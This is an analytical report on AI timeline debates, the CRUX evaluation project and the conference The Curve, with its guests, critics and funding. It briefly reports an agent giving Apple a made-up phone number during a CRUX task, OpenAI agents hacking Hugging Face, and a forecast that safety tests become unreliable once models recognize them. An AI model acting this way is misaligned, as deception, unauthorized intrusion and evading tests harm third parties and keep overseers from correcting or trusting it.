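Two people can agree that something will "probably not" happen when one gives it a 45% chance and the other gives it 1%. The *AI 2027* team says it agrees "only barely" with "probably not" for 2029. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The two sides still disagree about whether automated research alone could produce strong AGI.

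The agreement on policy is more impressive because it does not depend on who is right about the long term. All five think AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should check their systems, and whistleblowers need stronger protection. They also oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and they want governments to watch for rapid AI progress in secret. But these are general principles. A bill would also have to specify penalties, costs and which companies it covers, and people who agree on the principles often disagree on those details.

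### The promised metrics

The authors ended by promising metrics that would help distinguish their two futures before either arrives. They do not appear to have published a joint set by December 2026. The closest thing is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced in April 2026 in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. The paper's 17 authors include Narayanan, Toner and Newman. Carlini commented on the design of the first task, and conversations with Kokotajlo informed the project.

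CRUX gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks, and researchers then study in detail what the agents did. In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but someone had to help it when it couldn't find its login credentials, and it gave Apple a made-up phone number. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and most of the rest was spent checking whether Apple had approved it.

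Such tests address whether success on benchmarks carries over to ordinary work, a question that divides the two camps. But Kapoor and colleagues do not specify which results would favor *AI 2027* and which would favor *AI as Normal Technology*. They also acknowledge that one or a few runs are not enough to compare AI systems reliably. Without thresholds set in advance, both sides could cite the app as support, one pointing to the finished product and the other to the phone number.

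Evidence from outside these projects has changed some minds. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, then tried newer ones two months later and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin also thinks the argument that AI is useless is effectively dead, because customers now spend tens of billions of dollars on it. But in July 2026 he still listed four unresolved disagreements about when AGI will arrive, including one about the gap between tidy, checkable tasks and messy ones.

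### How the shared forecasts have held up

The benchmark forecast seems accurate so far. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that AI had already saturated many prominent benchmarks, meaning that scores were too high to distinguish between good systems. They listed Humanity's Last Exam among the exceptions. The best score on that test was about 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced it in a January 2025 paper of the same name. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

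The expectation that AI would keep failing at practical work has also held up, at least for professional tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

The authors did much worse on scientific discovery. They expected AI to still be unable in early 2029 to "independently discover new science". In a November 2026 blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof, with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. These proofs were part of a larger trend. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*,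 from December 2026, the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

Whether this refutes the forecast depends partly on what "independently" means. People had posed these problems long before, and in some cases also did a good deal of work on the results. Aaronson's post also covers a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The algorithm's three human authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their part was to verify, simplify and clarify. If "independently" means that AI must choose the question, solve it, check the answer and explain why it matters without human help, these examples may fall short.

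But that is a very strict standard. A mathematician who solves a famous problem has made an independent discovery even if someone else posed it and colleagues checked the proof. On this ordinary reading, AI passed the test in mathematics more than two years before the date in the forecast. The authors could still reply that they meant experimental science, where a researcher has to collect data from the world and a proof checker doesn't help. The mathematical results don't settle whether AI has passed the test there.

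The camps' agreement on this forecast did not make it accurate. In another example, from the 2022 tournament, the experts predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters predicted 2035. In July 2026 the news agency AFP reported that two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores at that year's contest. A search for cruxes can easily miss a mistake that people share, because it focuses on the points where they differ.

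The proofs may not bring the camps closer on risk either. One question in the 2023 study was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, a yes would put the median risk estimate at 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics. Those were also the two groups' medians at the end of the project, so they had in effect predicted that a yes would leave their disagreement unchanged.

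### What attendees of The Curve reported

The institute asked a few attendees of the 2025 conference for short reflections, which it published in Second Thoughts. These show that some people came away with ideas they had not expected, but not how common this was or how long it lasted, because the institute chose whom to ask and nobody recorded the attendees' views beforehand.

Jack Clark, then head of policy at Anthropic, noticed that alignment researchers in the Bay Area and the hard right both worry that AI could do so much damage to society that companies should deploy it very carefully. He thought the two groups might form a coalition. If he is right, the conference revealed an existing agreement rather than changing anyone's mind. Such a coalition could still influence policy, even if its members agreed on little else.

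Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta, came to think that people who fear AI and people who are excited about it often start from the same facts but differ in their sense of "pace, control, and trust". She gave transparency as an example of a policy both can support, one side because it could reveal early signs of danger and the other because it would encourage people to adopt AI. Her account fits the policy agreements in the joint essay, but not the forecasting studies, where people disagreed sharply about what AI would eventually do. Pace is also partly a factual question, so the two sides may share fewer facts than she suggests.

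Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, heard dozens of suggestions on AI safety and student privacy that her union had not considered. She hoped to use them in training and policy, a practical benefit that did not depend on resolving any dispute.

Alexandra Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, went to The Curve to get more people to care about privacy. She found more common ground than she expected with leaders on the left and right. Almost everyone worried about how much an AI assistant could learn from a person's email, calendar and home sensors, and about governments seeking that data from companies. She ended by asking whether these shared concerns could lead to shared solutions.

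## Praise and criticism of the institute as a neutral convener

Most of what people have written about the institute is about The Curve, its conference, and nearly all of it comes from attendees. They like the mix of guests and the quality of the conversation. Some also complain, mainly about what the guests leave undiscussed and how detached the conference is from the outside world.

### What attendees praise

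The journalist Kevin Roose said The Curve "felt like an event where history was happening". The Golden Gate Institute for AI quotes him on the conference website, along with Dean Ball, who reported "five amazing conversations in the last hour". In the reflections that Second Thoughts collected in 2025, Sam Hammond called The Curve "the single best AI conference" and said he had learned how easily conservative think-tankers, Hollywood actors, labor leaders and safety researchers could talk to one another. Randi Weingarten thought the participants' broad expertise had helped ideas spread between fields.

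Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for the right-wing show War Room, praised the event in unusual terms. He called it "an incubator for ideological mutants" and joked that he had worn tinfoil to protect his brain, but he enjoyed himself and wrote that "something about the vibe made learning irresistible". His praise is more convincing than most because he arrived expecting to dislike the ideas.

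All five quotations appear on the institute's own pages, and all five people quoted have been on the program. To its credit, the institute links to less flattering reviews in the same roundup and thanks its "constructive critics".

Praise published elsewhere also comes from insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose review contains several of the criticisms below, found the average quality of attendees outstanding. Someone who helped staff The Curve wrote in a LessWrong post, *reflections on the curve 2025* (2025), that the event is most valuable as a place where people from government, AI companies and safety research get to know each other personally. These accounts are good evidence that opponents at The Curve talk civilly, which the institute's strategy requires. But none of the five people the institute quotes mentions a crux that the event uncovered.

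### Who gets in

Because The Curve is meant only for people who expect AI to be transformative, it leaves out one side of a basic dispute.

An informal poll at the 2025 edition shows how strongly attendees leaned toward expecting AI to bring very large changes. They could place pins on a board to rate AI on a "technological Richter scale". An 8 put AI in the range of cars, electricity and the internet, a 9 put it with fire and agriculture, and a 10 meant a change as large as the rise of the human species. Mowshowitz reported dozens of pins, most of them around 10 and only one as low as a high 8. The board's organizer then explained in a comment that even this pin was not a vote but one of three starter pins, placed at 8, 9 and 10 to show people how the board worked. The organizer had guessed that some attendees would go lower, but none did.

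The board probably shows more agreement than there was. Only dozens of the roughly 350 attendees took part, and they could see where others had put their pins. Sayash Kapoor, whose "normal technology" view would presumably put AI around 8, was at the conference, so either he did not vote or he chose a higher number than his writing suggests. The Golden Gate Institute for AI also lists Timothy B. Lee and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI's abilities, among participants in the first two editions, so well-known skeptics do get in if they are willing to discuss a future they doubt.

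The institute can also point to the range of its 2026 speakers, a mix of people few events put on the same program. They included Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Lauren McFerran, who runs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. A leader from each of the campaign groups Humans First and Parents RISE! also spoke.

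But groups with different interests can make similar forecasts. A venture capital firm and a union federation, for example, may want opposite laws while both expecting AI to transform work. Of the 88 speakers announced on the 2026 website, 12 held posts at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or OpenAI's foundation. Marcus, Kapoor and Lee were not on the list, but they may still have attended, since the institute promised many more names.

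The admission rule has a reasonable defense. People who accept a premise can get further in working out its consequences if they don't have to spend the weekend defending it, and skeptics can hold their own conferences. But the rule does affect how much weight outsiders should give the results, because when attendees report surprising common ground, part of it is agreement the organizers required for admission.

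### What the guests left undiscussed

Mowshowitz's sharpest complaint is that some people at the 2025 conference disagreed strongly but never argued it out, even though the event was designed to bring disagreements to the surface. His example is a pseudonymous attendee called Deepfates, who told people about working for a "rogue AI" to build technology that spreads autonomous agents, and was met with "polite confusion". Deepfates and many of the other guests have a very deep dispute about values. In Mowshowitz's reading, Deepfates would be content for AIs to end up in charge, which those guests regard as the catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

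Mowshowitz also thought that many sessions avoided the main factual question. Speakers discussed AI's effects on privacy, jobs or democracy while silently assuming that its abilities would stall not far above their current level. He found elements of this in a talk by Josh Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, which Achiam posted as *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*. Achiam openly said that he was mostly assuming researchers had solved alignment. Mowshowitz did not object to that assumption, since listeners could take it into account, but he did object to those that speakers left unstated.

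Part of the reply is that the program did address the question, in Kapoor's three-hour session with Kokotajlo and in Lee's debate with Shlegeris. Mowshowitz missed the debate because he had chosen another talk. He also avoided most conversations about timelines, and walked away when a group overruled his objection to the subject. The organizers had told guests to follow their own interests, so they could not make anyone discuss the disagreements.

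Mowshowitz's own views also affect which assumptions he thinks need defending. He thinks a future in which AI stalls is "almost certainly very different from our own", so sessions set in that future looked to him like evasion. A skeptic could make the same complaint about sessions that assume rapid progress. Pariser reports that one panel in 2026 assumed companies would have deployed "clearly superhuman capabilities" by the third quarter of 2027. The panel at least stated this assumption openly, but anyone who doubted it would have had to raise the matter elsewhere.

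### A closed room

Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the AI newsletter Transformer, moderated the closing talk at the 2025 conference and wrote that leaving it "felt like coming back from the Moon". His Transformer article *We’re all behind The Curve* contrasts the attendees, who were asking whether democracy could survive an AI boom, with a public that was asking whether markets could survive an AI crash. He believes the attendees may well be right, which he thinks makes the gap worse.

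The writer Afra Wang called the conference "the room where it happens" and wrote her account for readers who were not there. Those readers depend on what guests choose to share. Wang and Hashim shared a good deal, but each saw only some of the sessions, and the confidentiality rule covered others.

The usual defense is that people need privacy to speak candidly, and the institute reduces the drawbacks of that privacy by recording some sessions and posting the videos. Anyone can watch Achiam's talk, for example, and decide whether Mowshowitz's complaint is fair. The private sessions are likely to be those in which speakers depart furthest from what they say in public, so the recordings probably understate both the candor and the disagreement.

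Privacy is easier to justify when people are exchanging arguments than when they are negotiating. In a guest post for Second Thoughts, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment described the "grand bargain" on AI regulation as a coalition of people who share a faith in technology. The coalition would oppose "political grifters and growing technosceptical forces" and set up a framework before AI politics turned uglier. Technoskeptics had the most to lose from such a deal but were poorly represented in discussions of it. However, Congress would have had to approve any deal in public, and by 2026 the conference speakers included members of Congress and more people from unions and campaign groups.

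Leicht worried that the cooperation would not survive outside the event. He saw few attendees attack each other unfairly, even over child safety, a bitter subject elsewhere. But many of them had fought on opposite sides of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and distrust remained. Each camp wondered whether the other would keep a bargain, and some people hoped to get more by outmaneuvering the other camp. Leicht asked each camp to stop treating the other's defeat as a goal in itself.

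Leicht saw mixed evidence in the weeks after the 2025 conference. A public call to prohibit superintelligence confirmed many observers' worst suspicions about safety advocates, and angry posts about Anthropic made others doubt that accelerationists would compromise. Meanwhile, Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, wrote a calmer post about his differences with the safety movement. Among other things, he asked for more conversations between people with short timelines and skeptics such as Kapoor, which The Curve had just hosted. His request suggests that an influential official wanted the kind of conversation the institute arranges, though Leicht does not claim that the conference gave Krishnan the idea. Krishnan spoke at the 2026 conference.

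### Neutrality and money

In a note added to Leicht's post, the institute said it was "not endorsing specific policy proposals". But a company that opposed basic transparency measures could fairly say that the institute had already taken a side, because in the founding announcement Newman criticized the failure to adopt them.

Supporting disclosure is a mild position, however. Both camps in the joint essay on *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* supported it, and an organization that wants evidence to settle disputes has an obvious reason to want companies to publish more. The institute also has an older and broader commitment to the view that AI is important. The organizers of The Curve ask how to get the best outcomes from transformative AI, and one of the institute's four topics is how to speed the adoption of beneficial uses. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype, or who wants to stop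 it, would not start with either question.

How much the institute's own opinions matter depends on its role. A host can have opinions and still run a fair debate if it invites both sides and gives them equal time. The Golden Gate Institute for AI also wants to interpret the debate, offering itself as "the organization you can turn to for clarity and insight" when perspectives conflict. An interpreter decides which disagreements are important and how to phrase them, and readers have a harder time noticing bias in those decisions than in a guest list. Newman's practice of showing drafts to the people he writes about is a useful safeguard.

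The institute's known funding gives little reason to doubt its neutrality. The Packard Foundation gave its grant as core support, which normally pays for an organization's general work rather than a particular project. The foundation refers to "the transition to a world with powerful artificial intelligence", so it appears to share the institute's premise, but there is no public evidence that it has influenced what the institute writes or whom it invites.

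Sponsorship of the conference raises a more practical issue, because sponsors could buy a place on the program. The Golden Gate Institute for AI offered these packages for an edition of about 250 people, the size it planned for 2025:

| Package | Price | Number available | Session included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $80,000 | 1 | Prime time, main stage |
| Gold | $40,000 | 3 | Prime time, secondary stage |
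| Silver | $20,000 | 4 | One session |
| Bronze | $8,000 | Unlimited | None |

If all eight packages that included a session had sold at the listed price, they would have brought in $280,000. The institute named no buyers on that page, and it did not say whether staff would approve the topics or tell the audience which sessions were sponsored. Paid sessions are common at conferences, and many are good. But this event relies on being seen as neutral, and the institute could easily show which sessions were paid for by listing each sponsor and the sessions it bought.

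### The Curve in October 2026

Many attendees at the third edition seemed worried about the same thing, which made it harder to describe as a meeting between opposed camps. Pariser found the mood sunny on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath. One employee of an AI company compared the moment to December 2019, just before Covid spread around the world. A friend at another company told Pariser that the companies had plans for controlling their systems for the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan after that.

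A panel on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) opened with a scenario for 2027. Early in the year, AI agents write most of the code and people design the experiments. By midyear, the agents run most experiments and people read summaries. By the end of the year, the agents set the research agenda, and safety tests have become unreliable because the models recognize them. Most people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept this timeline, and thought the cycle would begin in three to six months unless something changed.

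In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reports that multiple speakers suggested limiting how intelligent future AI systems may become. Taken far enough, this would amount to a ban on superhuman AI. The speakers gave few details, but Newton lists some possible limits, such as restricting the use of the most advanced models in AI research, capping a system's computing power or how many copies of it can run, or stopping companies from deploying models above some level of ability. He adds that nobody yet has the means to enforce such limits, that no single company or country could impose them, and that the US government opposes them. He also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

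A year after Leicht described the public call to prohibit superintelligence as divisive, speakers at The Curve were entertaining something close to it. Events may have persuaded people who used to disagree, or the organizers may have gathered people inclined to agree. These explanations have very different implications for the institute.

Events had given people reasons to worry. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and one AI company leader told the conference that this had substantially increased his concern about losing control. OpenAI and Anthropic had also published accounts of their progress toward recursive self-improvement. The change reached well beyond Berkeley, since more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. If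 the organizers chose guests by the same standard every year, that would have made attendees more worried than the public each time, but it would not explain why the worry grew.

Selection still matters because the guest list changed between the editions, and people who had become frightened may have been keener to come. The Chatham House Rule also prevented Newton from naming the speakers, so readers cannot tell whether they included accelerationists who had changed their minds or only safety advocates who had held this view for years. Only the first would be remarkable evidence that a dispute was closing. Newton wrote only that there "appears to be agreement" among speakers, and Pariser warned that he had seen a small part of the event.

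Both explanations are probably partly right. The hacking incident and the companies' own reports are public evidence that would worry a fair-minded observer anywhere, but the apparent consensus on what to do about them is based on a few unnamed people. People also agreed less about dates than it seemed. Helen Toner said that "long timelines aren't what they used to be", but she expected a minimal form of superintelligence "soon", by which she meant perhaps five to ten years. Someone who expects it in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2036 have different reasons to want a cap, and might want the cap at different times.

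Newton describes a larger, continuing argument between the leaders of AI companies, who say a catastrophe could come as soon as 2027, and a US government that has wavered between something like a licensing system and urging companies to go faster. He also considers it an open question whether self-improvement is possible with current methods. Ege Erdil's objection that automated researchers would run short of computing power for experiments is no weaker because attendees at a Berkeley conference found the opposite view convincing. The attendees' fears are easier to check than most of what the institute has published because they came with a timeframe of three to six months from the conference, which falls between January and April 2027.
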